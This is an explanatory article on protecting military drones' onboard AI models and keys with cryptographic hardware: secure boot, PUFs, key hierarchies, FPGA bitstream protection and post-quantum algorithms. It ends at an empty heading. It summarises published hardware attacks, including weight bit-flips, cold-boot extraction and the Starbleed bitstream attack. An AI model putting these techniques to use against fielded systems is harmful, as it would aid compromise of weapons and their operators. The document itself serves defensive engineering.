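# Cryptographic security hardware for military AI systems

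## Military AI devices, their attackers and the meaning of protection

Cryptographic security hardware is circuitry that stores secret keys, encrypts and checks data, and controls which software a device will run. Bank cards and phones have used it for decades. Armed forces have a newer need for it because their drones, missiles and sensors increasingly run neural networks on board, and some of these devices end up in enemy-held territory with the network, recordings and keys still inside. The hardware has to stop anyone who recovers a device from reading its contents, and stop anyone from altering a device that its owner still trusts.

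### The model and the chip that runs it

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. During training, developers run the network on many examples and adjust the weights until the outputs are right often enough. *Inference* means using the trained network on new data. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents the split between training and inference as what makes AI on small devices possible, since the heavy computation happens in a data centre and a compressed model can then run on a small processor.

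An image detector runs inference layer by layer, starting with a camera frame, which is a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the result on. The last layer outputs a list of boxes with labels and scores, such as "lorry, 0.91". The weights do not change during inference.

An *accelerator* is a chip, or part of one, built to do these multiplications fast and with little power, mostly by doing many of them at once. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) explains that the weights and intermediate results don't fit in the accelerator's small internal memory, so they are kept in *external memory*. This memory is on separate chips, connected to the accelerator by a set of wires called a bus. An attacker who can probe the bus can read and change the data it carries. Some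 newer designs stack the memory inside the accelerator's package, which puts those wires out of reach.

A small reconnaissance drone, for example, might have a detector with 25 million one-byte weights, which fill 25 megabytes of external memory, and a camera that delivers 30 frames a second. If the accelerator cannot hold the whole model internally and fetches every weight again for each frame, the bus carries 750 megabytes of weights a second, and the complete model crosses it in a thirtieth of a second.

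Comparable drones are in service. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that processes its images on board with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin and has more than 500 systems deployed in Ukraine. The Orin is a civilian computer module, and Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists several Russian weapons that also contain it.

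The drone could in principle radio its video to a data centre and get the detections back, but radio links are unreliable on a battlefield. Both sides in Ukraine jam communications, and a transmitter also gives away its position. Even a working link adds delay and uses bandwidth. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported for a Norwegian engineering magazine that jamming is forcing AI onto drones there. Pilots still fly by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. The gain seems large. CSIS, drawing on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, puts the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. These figures deserve a little caution because some of those interviewed had a product to sell.

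A device that carries its own AI model has limited power, memory and space. High-end chips often need far more power than a small aircraft can supply, and the models that fit on board are often inferior to the best ones, according to *Summary of ‘Onboard AI’* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Protective circuits have to fit within the same limits.

### What there is to steal or alter

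The weights are the main prize, but a captured drone holds other things as well.

| On board | Gain from reading it | Gain from changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy of the detector, and a test bench for ways to fool it | A detector that overlooks chosen vehicles |
| Sensor recordings | Knowledge of what the drone's owner has seen | False imagery for the owner's analysts |
| Mission data (routes, terrain images, target lists) | Launch areas and intentions | A drone that flies somewhere else |
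| Keys | Everything they protect, on every device that shares them | Acceptance of the attacker's own files as genuine |
| Firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware) | Software flaws and radio protocols | Security checks that no longer run |

When an enemy captures a drone, much of the harm is to drones it has not captured. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, points out that inputs crafted to fool one model often fool other models trained for the same task. A paint pattern that hides a lorry from the stolen detector may therefore hide it from the rest of the fleet, and perhaps from the detector's successor. Extracted firmware and protocols also help an attacker against devices still in the field.

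### Three cryptographic tools

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. It turns readable data, or plaintext, into ciphertext, which looks like random bytes. The usual method is AES. *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), published by NIST, the US standards institute, specifies it for blocks of 128 bits and keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. The drone's model fills about 1.56 million such blocks. At a trillion guesses a second, finding a 128-bit key by trial would take about five billion billion years on average, so attackers look for where the device stores the key. With encryption, the owner has to guard 16 or 32 bytes instead of 25 million. Encryption does not prevent alteration. In some common modes of use, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, and the accelerator will multiply by the altered weight without detecting the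 change.

A message authentication code (MAC) detects alteration. It is a short tag, often 128 bits long, that the device computes from the data and a secret key and stores beside the data. When the device reads the data back, it recomputes the tag and checks that it matches the stored one. Someone who changes a weight without knowing the key has to guess the new tag, with a 1 in 2^128 chance of success per guess if the tag is 128 bits long. The same key is used to create and check tags, so if a whole fleet shares one key, an enemy who extracts it from a single drone can forge data for all of them.

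Public-key signatures avoid this by using two keys. The developer signs a file with a private key kept on its own premises. The drone carries only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. An enemy who takes the drone apart completely learns nothing that helps to sign a false update, as long as the scheme's mathematics holds. The public key need not be secret, but the drone must store it where nobody can replace it, because an attacker who substitutes their own public key can sign any file and the drone will accept it. Signatures also take much more computation than MACs, so designers use them for what a device checks once, such as its software at start-up or a new model file, and use symmetric methods for the constant traffic between accelerator and memory.

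### Four goals that fail separately

A device can be secure in several senses, and it can meet one without meeting the others. *Confidentiality* means that outsiders cannot read the data. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered the data or the computation. *Freshness* means that data read back is the latest version, not an old copy that was once valid. *Availability* means that the device works when its owner needs it.

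Only confidentiality failed in a Russian strike drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The drone flew as its makers intended, but its computer module was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts read its terrain images and code, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times.

Lee and colleagues describe an attack on the integrity of an object detector that had correctly found a human and a horse in a picture. After researchers flipped 30 bits in its stored weights, it reported a chair. Another group needed only 10 to 20 flips to reduce a network's accuracy to the level of random guessing. The drone's model has 200 million bits, so twenty flips would change one bit in ten million, and the damage would persist in every later frame because an inference accelerator never updates its weights. The researchers had to know the whole model to choose such effective bits,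 so if the model were secret, an attacker would have to breach its confidentiality first. In another experiment, attackers who knew nothing about the model used clock glitches, which are brief disturbances of the signal that paces a chip. Glitches in 0.1 per cent of clock cycles significantly degraded the network's accuracy by corrupting its arithmetic, while the stored weights stayed intact.

A hypothetical case illustrates freshness. Suppose the developer ships version 7 of the drone's detector because version 6 overlooks vehicles under netting. Someone with access to the storage then restores version 6 with its genuine signature. No secret has leaked, the detector is exactly as the developer signed it, and the drone still flies, but it again overlooks vehicles under netting. A signature or a MAC alone cannot detect this rollback. The device also needs a record of the current version number,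 stored where an attacker cannot set it back.

Protection can itself make a device unavailable. Some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering, and Oesch and colleagues note that an attacker who can trigger this erasure deliberately may be able to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. On the drone, the detector would stop working in mid-flight, although nobody had read or changed any data. Cryptography can do little to prevent this. NIST's list of the services that cryptographic techniques can provide includes confidentiality and several kinds of authentication, but not availability.

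An adversarial image, a picture or pattern designed to mislead a network, can cause a further failure outside all four, because it can fool a detector whose weights are secret, unaltered and up to date.

### Who is attacking, and with what

The Oak Ridge paper sorts attackers by the access they have. Applied to the drone, its four profiles look like this:

- **A1, queries only.** The attacker chooses inputs and observes the outputs that the device exposes by design. An enemy who repaints a lorry and watches whether the drone starts to circle it has this much.
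- **A2, control of software.** The attacker controls an application, a driver or the operating system, for instance through a malicious file that arrived over the data link.
- **A3, possession of the device.** The attacker holds the drone, can read its storage, use its debug interfaces (connections left over for testing), measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions, and attempt a limited range of induced faults.
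- **A4, laboratory access.** The attacker can also open the chip's package and place microscopic probes on the circuit.

The attacker profiles are not strictly ranked. A2 can cause some faults through software alone, and an attacker who holds the drone does not automatically control the protected part of its processor. Oesch and colleagues also treat two threats separately, sabotage in the supply chain and theft of the keys with which the developer signs releases. In their main capture scenario, they assume that the model's owner and the release process are trustworthy and that any connected network is secure. The assumption about the network is a large one. In 2021, intruders got into 150,000 cameras from the company Verkada, some of whose AI ran on the cameras themselves, after the company had neglected basics such as strong passwords and network controls. Hardware protection in the cameras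 would not have made up for those failures.

A security claim should specify the attacker's resources, including the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment, and the number of captured devices. Without these details, "resists power analysis" is close to meaningless. A testable claim would be that a team with ten drones, a million measurements from each and three months failed to extract the key. The number of devices matters particularly for cheap weapons. By CSIS's count, Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI functions. An enemy facing production on that scale can expect to collect many copies of the same model and ruin a few while learning how to attack it.

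The paper is a survey that compares eight defences and reports no experiments of its own. Isolating the model from other software works against A2 and some of A3, and techniques that reduce leakage through power use cover part of A3. The comparison lists none of the eight as stopping A4, so a designer has to justify a physical barrier against A4 separately.

### Anti-tamper and critical program information

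American defence policy calls what must be protected *critical program information*. The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) defines it as US "capability elements that contribute to the warfighters' technical advantage" and whose compromise would undermine American military preeminence. Software algorithms and specific hardware can both qualify, whether they are in the weapon or in its training or maintenance equipment. The definition predates the present generation of military AI and does not mention model weights, but a detector that rivals lack would seem to fit it.

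*Anti-tamper* is the engineering that protects this information inside a weapon. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive that also covers exported weapons, describes it as "systems engineering activities intended to prevent or delay exploitation". Its purpose is to impede the development of countermeasures, unintended transfer of technology and alteration of the system, all of which can follow from reverse engineering.

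Policy ties the strength of protection to *exposure*, the likelihood that an adversary will obtain the item, and to the *consequence of compromise*, which includes the time and resources needed to regain the lost advantage. For the small drone, exposure is close to certain, and the consequence depends on how fast its owner can replace the compromised technology. Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets so that they can retrain them quickly, and CSIS reports that they encrypt the onboard software because an adversary can copy a hardware design within weeks. If a developer replaces the detector every two months, protection that delays an adversary for three is largely sufficient. A three-month delay would be inadequate for a missile seeker meant to serve for twenty years. Even for the drone, replacing the model is only a partial defense, because an attack on one model often works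 on the next.

The policy has four aims, as the Department of Defense explains them: deter (discourage exploitation), impede (delay it), detect (identify a tamper event) and respond (take an action or impose a penalty after the event). An enemy who expects to find only ciphertext may leave the drone alone. Encrypted memory and locked debug interfaces delay an enemy who tries anyway. A sensor may detect that someone has opened the case, and the chip may then erase its keys.

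The directives are public, but most of the techniques are not. The Air Force runs the anti-tamper programme and maintains the rules on which parts of it are classified. Evaluators from outside each weapons programme check the designs but do not publish the results. Public information about how well a given protection works therefore comes mostly from civilian research and from vendors.

### One drone, captured off and captured running

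Suppose the enemy captures the reconnaissance drone twice. The first time, it has lain in a field for a day with a dead battery. The second time, it has landed softly in a net, with its battery half full and its detector still running.

In the drone from the field, the external memory is empty, because this kind of memory (DRAM) needs power to keep its contents. The model survives only in the storage chip from which the drone loads it at start-up. If the developer left the file unencrypted, or stored the key next to it, an attacker with A3 access can copy the model. If the key is inside the processor, the enemy has 25 megabytes of ciphertext and a chip that can decrypt it. The enemy can try to extract the key, which may take the laboratory of profile A4, or charge the battery and switch the drone on. A drone that starts without outside help will decrypt its model for anybody, and the enemy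 can then study the running drone on a workbench, with instruments attached and no deadline. A designer can prevent this by making start-up depend on something that is not on board, such as a code from the ground station, but then a soldier without the code cannot use the drone.

In the drone from the net, the software has already passed its checks, the operator has entered the code, and the weights are in external memory in whatever form the accelerator reads them. Oesch and colleagues warn that a model can be encrypted in storage and authenticated at start-up and still be exposed while it runs. If the memory holds plaintext, an attacker with a probe on the bus can collect the entire model during a single frame without the key. The memory may also contain recent images and the keys of the current radio session, which the drone in the field had lost.

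However, the running drone can still defend itself, because it has power to run sensors, erase its key and overwrite the weights. Overwriting 25 megabytes as fast as the accelerator reads them would take about 33 milliseconds. Knowing when to do it is harder. A rough landing among friendly troops may produce motion-sensor readings much like those of a capture, and a false alarm leaves the owner without a working drone.

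DRAM keeps its contents for a while after the power is cut, and for longer in the cold. Lee and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this on a commercially available accelerator for small devices. It required physical access, low temperatures and an abnormal start of the host processor, the general-purpose chip that feeds the accelerator. The attackers also had to know the format in which the software stores its models, which can be public, and to repair the bits that had decayed. They recovered a working copy of the network. A drone that lost power moments ago on a winter night may therefore need to be treated like a running one, and a supplier's assurance that the model is "encrypted at rest" would not cover either.

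## Keys in hardware and secure start-up

Encrypting the drone's model file protects it only if an enemy cannot find the key, and the drone needs that key every time it starts. The developer can encrypt the key with another key, but then that second key has to be on board too. The chain of keys has to end in a secret stored in the hardware itself. The same hardware usually checks the first software to run. Engineers call this hardware the *root of trust*, because the rest of the device relies on it and cannot check it.

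### Where the first secret is kept

*Fuses* are tiny links inside a chip, each of which the maker or developer can burn once to record one bit. According to lecture slides from Graz University of Technology (2021), a key stored in fuses needs no battery, but nobody can change or clear it later. If a drone is lying in a field with a dead battery, the key is still in its chip, and an enemy with a laboratory can take as long as necessary to look for it.

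*Battery-backed memory* is ordinary memory with its own small battery. The owner can replace a key kept there, even remotely. Xilinx (2020), a chipmaker now owned by AMD, describes sending a new encrypted key over an insecure network and decrypting it inside the chip. When the battery runs down, the key disappears and everything encrypted with it becomes unreadable. This is useful if a drone has been captured, but it also happens to a drone that has spent too many years in a depot. The Graz slides describe fuses as "less secure than BBRAM" (battery-backed RAM), followed by a question mark. The doubt seems fair, because laboratories have also read keys from battery-backed memory. *The Unpatchable Silicon*, a 2020 paper on chip security by Ender, Moradi and Paar, mentions an attack in which researchers heated spots on a chip with a laser and worked out the key from changes in the current.

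A *physical unclonable function* (PUF) is a circuit or coating whose manufacturing variations yield a secret unique to one device, so the key does not have to be stored. One common kind uses SRAM, the fast memory inside most processors. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* that the transistors in each SRAM cell differ very slightly, and that this difference tips most cells to the same value every time the power comes on. The resulting pattern of zeros and ones is different on every chip. The pattern disappears when the power is off, so an enemy who opens a switched-off drone finds no stored key. However, it returns whenever the drone is switched on, even if the enemy does so.

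Firmware that reads an SRAM PUF's pattern must then overwrite it, or other software could copy it from memory. The pattern also appears only after a complete loss of power. Zeinzinger and colleagues warn that a dip in voltage can restart a processor while the SRAM keeps its old contents, and the device then fails to recover its secret. If a drone's motors caused such a dip, the drone could lose the use of its detector in mid-flight.

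### The same key from a noisy reading

Some SRAM cells are so evenly balanced that their values vary from one start-up to the next. A cryptographic key with one wrong bit is useless, so the device must derive exactly the same key from slightly different readings, a process called *fuzzy extraction*. *DUFT* (2026), a paper on SRAM PUFs, divides fuzzy extraction into error correction and privacy amplification.

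Error correction begins at the factory, in a step called enrolment. Suppose five cells read 10110 and the device is to attach the secret bit 1 to them. It repeats the secret bit five times, giving 11111, and compares the two strings position by position, writing a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. The result, 01001, is called *helper data*. The device can keep the helper data in ordinary storage, and it then discards the reading and the secret.

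At a later start the third cell comes up wrong and the reading is 10010. Comparing this with the helper data in the same way gives 11011. Four of the five bits are ones, so the secret bit is 1. An enemy who copies only the helper data learns that the cells read either 10110, with secret bit 1, or 01001, with secret bit 0. If the cells favour neither 0 nor 1, these two cases are equally likely and the enemy learns nothing about the secret bit. However, five cells yield only one secret bit.

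Cells often favour one value, and neighbouring cells can resemble each other, so an enemy can guess a bit with better than even odds. Privacy amplification deals with this by passing the recovered bits through a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input into a short, random-looking output, which is used as the key. A hash cannot add unpredictability, so a designer has to start with enough cells to make up for the bias.

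The amount of error correction a device needs depends on temperature. Zeinzinger and colleagues tested 14 boards of each of two closely related microcontrollers and compared their readings with a reference taken at 25 °C. On the noisier model, an average of 4.2 per cent of bits were wrong at 25 °C and 7.7 per cent at 50 °C, and the worst reading at 50 °C had 11.4 per cent wrong. If errors were independent, a 128-bit secret with five cells per bit would fail in about 9 per cent of starts at 25 °C and 41 per cent at 50 °C. With fifteen cells per bit, it would fail about once in 1,600 starts at 50 °C and use 1,920 of the chip's million or so cells. Correction therefore takes little memory, but the designer has to know the noise level in advance. The tests went no lower than 10 °C, although the chips are rated down to −40 °C, and noise grew as the temperature moved further from the reference.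 A developer who enrols a drone in a heated factory should therefore test that it starts reliably in the cold before it is used in winter.

Another approach is to use only reliable cells. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) describes switching an energy-harvesting sensor on and off up to 300 times at enrolment to find its most stable cells. A simple code that corrects a single error is then enough, and the hash produces 256 bits, which the sensor splits into two keys.

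### The Lincoln coprocessor

*Secure boot* is a start-up sequence that authenticates each piece of software before it runs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, has published an unusually complete design for it. In *Secure Embedded Systems*, Vai, Whelihan and colleagues (2016) apply the design to a hypothetical surveillance drone. They assume a high probability of losing the drone because it is small and operates close to the enemy.

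Their root of trust is a security coprocessor next to an ordinary commercial processor, together with an optical PUF. Light-emitting diodes on the circuit board shine through a thin polymer coating, and an image sensor records what arrives. Small differences in manufacture make the result unique to each board. Before deployment, the developers apply the coating and load the software, encrypted with a key derived from it. The drone then starts as follows:

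1. The coprocessor halts the main processor, so that no software can run yet.
2. It reads the PUF.
3. It derives the key, using fuzzy extraction to cancel the effects of temperature and ageing.
4. It decrypts the firmware and checks that this has succeeded. If the coating has changed, the key is wrong and the drone does not start.
5. It releases the main processor, which runs the firmware.
6. It authenticates and decrypts the operating system, and afterwards handles each application in the same way.

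The order matters because an altered program that runs first could report that everything after it is genuine.

Tampering with the coating damages it and permanently destroys the code, even while the board has no power, according to Vai and colleagues. An SRAM PUF cannot provide this protection. The usual alternative, a sealed case with electronic sensors, needs standby power for as long as the device is unattended. Fuzzy extraction is difficult to tune for the coating because it must tolerate changes caused by weather, but if it tolerates too much, it may also tolerate a small hole. *Robust Keys from Physical Unclonable Functions*, an earlier Lincoln paper by Spain, Fuller and colleagues (2014), addressed this by using machine learning to make the key respond more strongly to known physical attacks, though it is harder to train for attacks that nobody has thought of.

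The coprocessor's functions come from LOCKMA, Lincoln's software library for creating, distributing and protecting keys. Vai and colleagues put it into hardware because that is faster, uses less power and separates the keys from everyday programs. One of them, David Whelihan, had been lead architect of SHAMROCK, a self-contained cryptographic and key-management processor that won a laboratory invention award in 2012. LOCKMA can also check that the right boards are present. At start-up, a security manager verifies a signed list of permitted components, checks each component's credentials and only then sets up encrypted channels between them. An enemy who replaced the camera or accelerator board with one that records everything would therefore need valid credentials for it.

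The *trusted platform module* (TPM) is a security chip found in commercial computers. Vai and colleagues judged it inadequate for tactical use because its designers had to keep it cheap, unobtrusive and acceptable to consumers worried about privacy. It became an optional, passive part with low performance and too little physical protection. The operating system still has to fetch and use keys itself, and an enemy could replace the module while the computer is off. TPMs have since had software flaws too. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists one from 2026 in which timing differences could let an attacker who already has high privileges decrypt data meant for the module.

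The case for the Lincoln design rests more on judgement than on tests. In the published evaluation, the developers rated trustworthiness, protection and usability qualitatively for each phase of operation, and called these ratings subjective. They did not measure how long the coating would withstand a laboratory attack. They also concede that the user still has to trust the operating system while it runs, since secure boot cannot remove flaws from genuine software.

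An enemy can switch the drone on without disturbing the coating. LOCKMA offers partial protection because it can restrict an application to certain times or places. But an enemy with the drone on a workbench may be able to feed it a false time and false satellite-navigation signals. Requiring a code from the ground station gives stronger protection, with the inconvenience already described.

### A key hierarchy for the reconnaissance drone

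Extending the chain from software to the model takes several keys, arranged so that each one protects the next. Xilinx's *External Secure Storage* (2021) describes the first link: the chip uses its PUF key to encrypt a device key, which can then go into external storage. Xilinx advises using the PUF key as little as possible, because every use gives an attacker another chance to measure it. For the reconnaissance drone, a hierarchy might look like this:

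| Key or record | Where it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Derived from the PUF at each start | Encrypts the device key |
| Device key | Storage chip, encrypted with the root key | Encrypts the model key |
| Model key | Storage chip, encrypted with the device key | Encrypts the model file |
| Flight key | Working memory, during one flight | Encrypts that flight's recordings |
| Developer's public key | Storage chip, with its hash in fuses | Checks signatures on software and models |
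| Version counter | Fuses | Sets the oldest version the drone accepts |

Here the root key encrypts only two AES blocks instead of the 1.56 million that make up the model. A new model needs only a new model key. If the coprocessor erases the device key, the model becomes unreadable without any change to its 25 megabytes of data.

When the drone starts, the coprocessor checks the developer's signature on the model file, compares the version number with the counter, recovers the three keys in turn and decrypts the weights. The weights then go to the accelerator's external memory, which needs its own protection.

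The drone can protect recordings more strictly because it does not need to read them back. It can generate a random flight key, encrypt the video with it, and encrypt a copy of the flight key with the ground station's public key. Only the station's private key can decrypt that copy. Once the drone loses power and its memory fades, even someone who extracts the root key cannot watch the recordings. The drone that lands in a net with its power on still has the flight key and the current recording in memory.

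Fuses help prevent rollback because nobody can restore a burned one. After checking that version 7 of the detector works, the drone burns a fuse, and from then on it rejects version 6 even though its signature is genuine. Another method is to sign version 7 with a new key and revoke the old one, which invalidates everything the old key signed. One Xilinx family has 256 user fuses for this and other purposes. They would last 42 years with a new model every two months, but under nine months with a new one every day. Xilinx's *Zynq Ultrascale+ MPSoC Security Features* notes that the chip has room for the hashes of only two top-level public keys, so the owner can revoke only one and still have a working device. An enemy who blocks all updates can still keep a drone on version 6, because the drone burns the fuse only after it has version 7 working.

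The hierarchy gives much less protection to a model that the whole fleet shares. Because each drone has a different root key, an enemy who breaks into one cannot use its keys to decrypt another's recordings. But the drones all carry the same weights, so an enemy needs to extract them only once. Oesch and colleagues recommend giving each device its own credentials and limited authority, and preventing any device in the field from signing releases for the others. They add that revoking a device can cut it off from future updates but cannot recall weights that an enemy has already extracted.

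### Keys that last for one mission

The US Navy and Lincoln Laboratory have applied a similar idea to radio links. *A compact end cryptographic unit for tactical unmanned systems* (2019) describes a credit-card-sized module that takes in plaintext through one USB connection and sends out ciphertext through another. The module generates mission keys on board, distributes them, and destroys them when the mission ends or when someone compromises the unit. It uses only public algorithms, which the owner will have to replace as they age. In 2019 its developers expected the National Security Agency to certify it for data in transit up to the Secret level.

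Militaries traditionally load classified keys into a device before use, so they have to store, transport and guard those keys. If the device is lost, the owner has to work out what else the keys could open. With the Navy unit, an enemy who finds a crashed drone after the mission gets neither a secret algorithm nor the mission key. Recorded radio traffic from that mission should then stay unreadable if nobody can recompute the mission key from the unit's longer-lived credentials and the recorded messages. Cryptographers call this property *forward secrecy*.

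Capture during a mission is worse for the owner because the key is still in use. Destroying it "upon compromise" depends on the unit detecting the capture or on the owner getting a command through, and an enemy can block that command by jamming the link while lowering a net over the drone. The owner can still stop trusting the captured unit's credentials, and the next mission will use different keys. The unit protects only communications, so the detector's weights need their own key hierarchy.

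The module was the first stand-alone cryptographic unit to follow the Joint Communications Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JCAUS), a set of common interfaces that the US Department of Defense made standard in 2022. According to the trade publication R&D World, the module now distributes keys with digital certificates (signed statements linking a public key to a device), and an operator can unlock it remotely. Remote unlocking would be useful if a drone were captured, since the enemy could not start secure communications just by supplying power.

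### FPGAs and the Starbleed attack

The hypothetical drone described by Vai and colleagues runs target detection on a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip whose circuit is set after manufacture by a configuration file called a *bitstream*. Most FPGAs lose this circuit when the power goes off and reload it from an external storage chip. An attacker could copy an unencrypted bitstream to clone or study the design, or replace the bitstream to change what the hardware does.

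Manufacturers encrypt and authenticate FPGA bitstreams, which gives the chip its own form of secure boot. *BOLT* (2025), a paper on secure accelerators, describes how the chip loads the encrypted bitstream, checks its signature with a public key recorded in fuses, and decrypts it only if the signature is valid.

Xilinx's 7-Series chips decrypted the bitstream and acted on parts of it before checking the authentication tag at the end. In the Starbleed attack, Ender and colleagues used this flaw to read the decrypted bitstream without extracting the key. They altered an encrypted bitstream so that the chip put a small piece of decrypted data into a register they could read. The chip then detected the invalid tag and reset itself, but the register kept its contents. Each repetition revealed 32 bits in 7.9 milliseconds, and a complete bitstream of 53.5 million bits took 3 hours and 42 minutes.

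Breaking the encryption also broke authentication, because the key for the authentication tag was inside the encrypted bitstream. Attackers who could read that key could produce altered bitstreams that the chip accepted as genuine. They needed the encrypted file and access to a configuration interface, but no laboratory instruments, and on some systems they might have been able to carry out the attack remotely. Earlier attacks on the same chips had required power measurements or expensive optical equipment. If a manufacturer used one key for a whole product line, attackers with two captured devices could halve the time the attack took.

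Within a day of the report in September 2019, Xilinx confirmed the Starbleed flaw and said it could not repair existing chips because the faulty procedure is part of the silicon. The affected 7-Series brought in around 35 per cent of the company's revenue at the time. FPGAs can stay in service for decades, and military equipment is likely to contain old ones. The later UltraScale and UltraScale+ families were not vulnerable.

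*JustSTART* (Ender, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a way around the signature check on UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) says that devices using signatures without also enforcing encryption would load arbitrary bitstreams without an error. The owner can prevent this by burning a fuse that makes the chip refuse unencrypted bitstreams. Four months later, AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale 3D ICs and UltraScale+ 3D ICs* (2024) reported that its design software had sometimes produced encrypted bitstreams with insecure settings. An attacker could use one of these to forge bitstreams for any device with the same key.

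### Current FPGA protection and its limits

AMD last revised its guide to protecting these newer chips, application note XAPP1098, on 1 October 2026. Oesch and colleagues cite that revision and list the controls available on various chip families: encrypted and authenticated bitstreams, protected key storage, disabled debug and readback functions, voltage and temperature sensors, and automatic erasure of keys after tampering.

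AMD's *Developing Tamper-Resistant Designs with UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs* (2025), which has since been revised, describes two ways to make it harder to learn the key from the chip's power use, but a designer can use only one at a time.

| | Configuration counting | Authenticate, then decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| Key storage | Battery-backed memory only | Battery-backed memory or fuses |
| Least data decrypted with one key | 4 blocks (64 bytes) | 186 blocks on UltraScale+ (2,976 bytes) |
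| Larger bitstream | Yes | No |
| Key maintenance in the field | Yes | No |
| Replacing part of the circuit while it runs | Supported | Not supported |

Configuration counting and authenticating first both have to be combined with *key rolling*, changing keys repeatedly within the bitstream so that an attacker gets few measurements of each. Configuration counting exposes far less data per key, but it needs a battery and someone to load new keys regularly. Authenticating first with a key in fuses looks more practical for a cheap drone that stays in a crate until its single flight. A system in a staffed depot could use configuration counting.

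Laboratory attacks on the older chips have meanwhile improved. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026), a bulletin from February, reported that researchers had recovered plaintext from encrypted 7-Series bitstreams by optical measurements through the back of the chip. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026), published in September, described an attack on designs that do their own decryption in the reconfigurable part of the chip. This complicates the advice of Ender and colleagues, who had recommended such a design on a related chip family so that owners could repair a broken encryption scheme. Both attacks require profile A4. AMD tells customers that its guarantees of bitstream confidentiality do not cover a 7-Series device in an attacker's physical possession, and suggests protective enclosures or coatings where the risk is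 high. The guarantees therefore exclude capture, which is the main risk for a drone that its owner expects to lose.

Even a bitstream that nobody can read or forge does not protect the detector's weights if they are stored in a separate file. The bitstream describes the circuits that multiply, and the weights are the numbers they multiply by. The complete bitstream that Ender and colleagues recovered is 6.7 megabytes, much smaller than the drone's 25-megabyte model. After the FPGA loads its authenticated circuit, the circuit fetches the weights from external memory, where an enemy can still copy or change them.

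To prevent this, the developer can include in the bitstream a circuit that checks and decrypts the model file before use, with keys from the hierarchy above. A very small network may not need this circuit, because its weights can fit in the FPGA's internal memory, which the bitstream can initialize.

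## Cryptographic algorithms over a weapon's service life

If the drone's model key leaks, its owner can load a new one. Replacing the algorithm that uses the key is harder, and a weapon can easily outlast the algorithms it was built with. *Cryptographic agility* is the ability to replace an algorithm in equipment already in service.

Most of a device's cryptography is software that an update can change, but the first signature check at start-up is an exception. Its code is usually in read-only memory on the chip, and fuses hold the hash of the public key, so neither an attacker nor the owner can replace either. The US National Security Agency writes in *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) that firmware-signing algorithms are "frequently locked in for the life of a system".

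Anyone who found a way to compute the developer's private key from the public one could sign firmware that every drone in the fleet accepts. To fix this, the owner would have to replace the chips. The developer could send out an update with a better algorithm, but the read-only code would still accept the old signatures at the next start. A spare fuse slot for a second public key would not help, since the same code would check the new key's signatures with the same broken algorithm.

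### What a quantum computer would break

A quantum computer can do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary one. Small ones exist, but none can yet break the cryptography in use. NSA does not know when one will, and notes that expert estimates differ significantly. Such a machine would affect the drone's symmetric encryption very differently from its public-key cryptography.

Symmetric encryption protects the model file. The best general quantum attack on it, Grover's algorithm, finds one key among N in roughly √N steps. This cuts the search for an AES-128 key from 2^128 guesses to about 2^64 steps, and for an AES-256 key from 2^256 guesses to about 2^128 steps. At a trillion steps a second, 2^64 steps would take about half a year and 2^128 about 10^19 years. That rate is very generous to the attacker, because each step includes a complete AES computation on the quantum machine. At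 a million steps a second, finding even the AES-128 key would take about half a million years. The steps also have to run one after another, so a hundred machines would finish only ten times sooner than one.

AES-128 may therefore remain secure, but AES-256 removes the doubt with little overhead. Its key is 32 bytes instead of 16, and each block takes 14 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. The PUF also has to supply a longer secret. With fifteen cells per bit, as in the earlier example, 256 bits need 3,840 cells, and the drone would fail about once in 800 starts at 50 °C instead of once in 1,600.

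Signatures and key exchange are much more vulnerable to quantum computers. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a similar one-way problem with points on a curve. Shor's algorithm, known since 1994, would let a large quantum computer solve both problems and compute private keys from public ones. NSA says that longer RSA or elliptic-curve keys would not fix this.

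The urgency of moving to post-quantum cryptography depends on what a key protects. An enemy can copy the encrypted recordings from a captured drone now and decrypt them in 2040, if the drone locked its flight key with an elliptic-curve key belonging to the ground station. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a web page from October 2026, calls this "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later" and pairs it with "Trust Now, Forge Later", in which an attacker later forges signatures that devices still trust. Forged firmware is useful only while those devices are in service. The reconnaissance drone will probably be wrecked long before 2040, but a missile delivered in 2027 for twenty years of service has to withstand the attacks possible in 2046.

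### The Lincoln coprocessor ten years on

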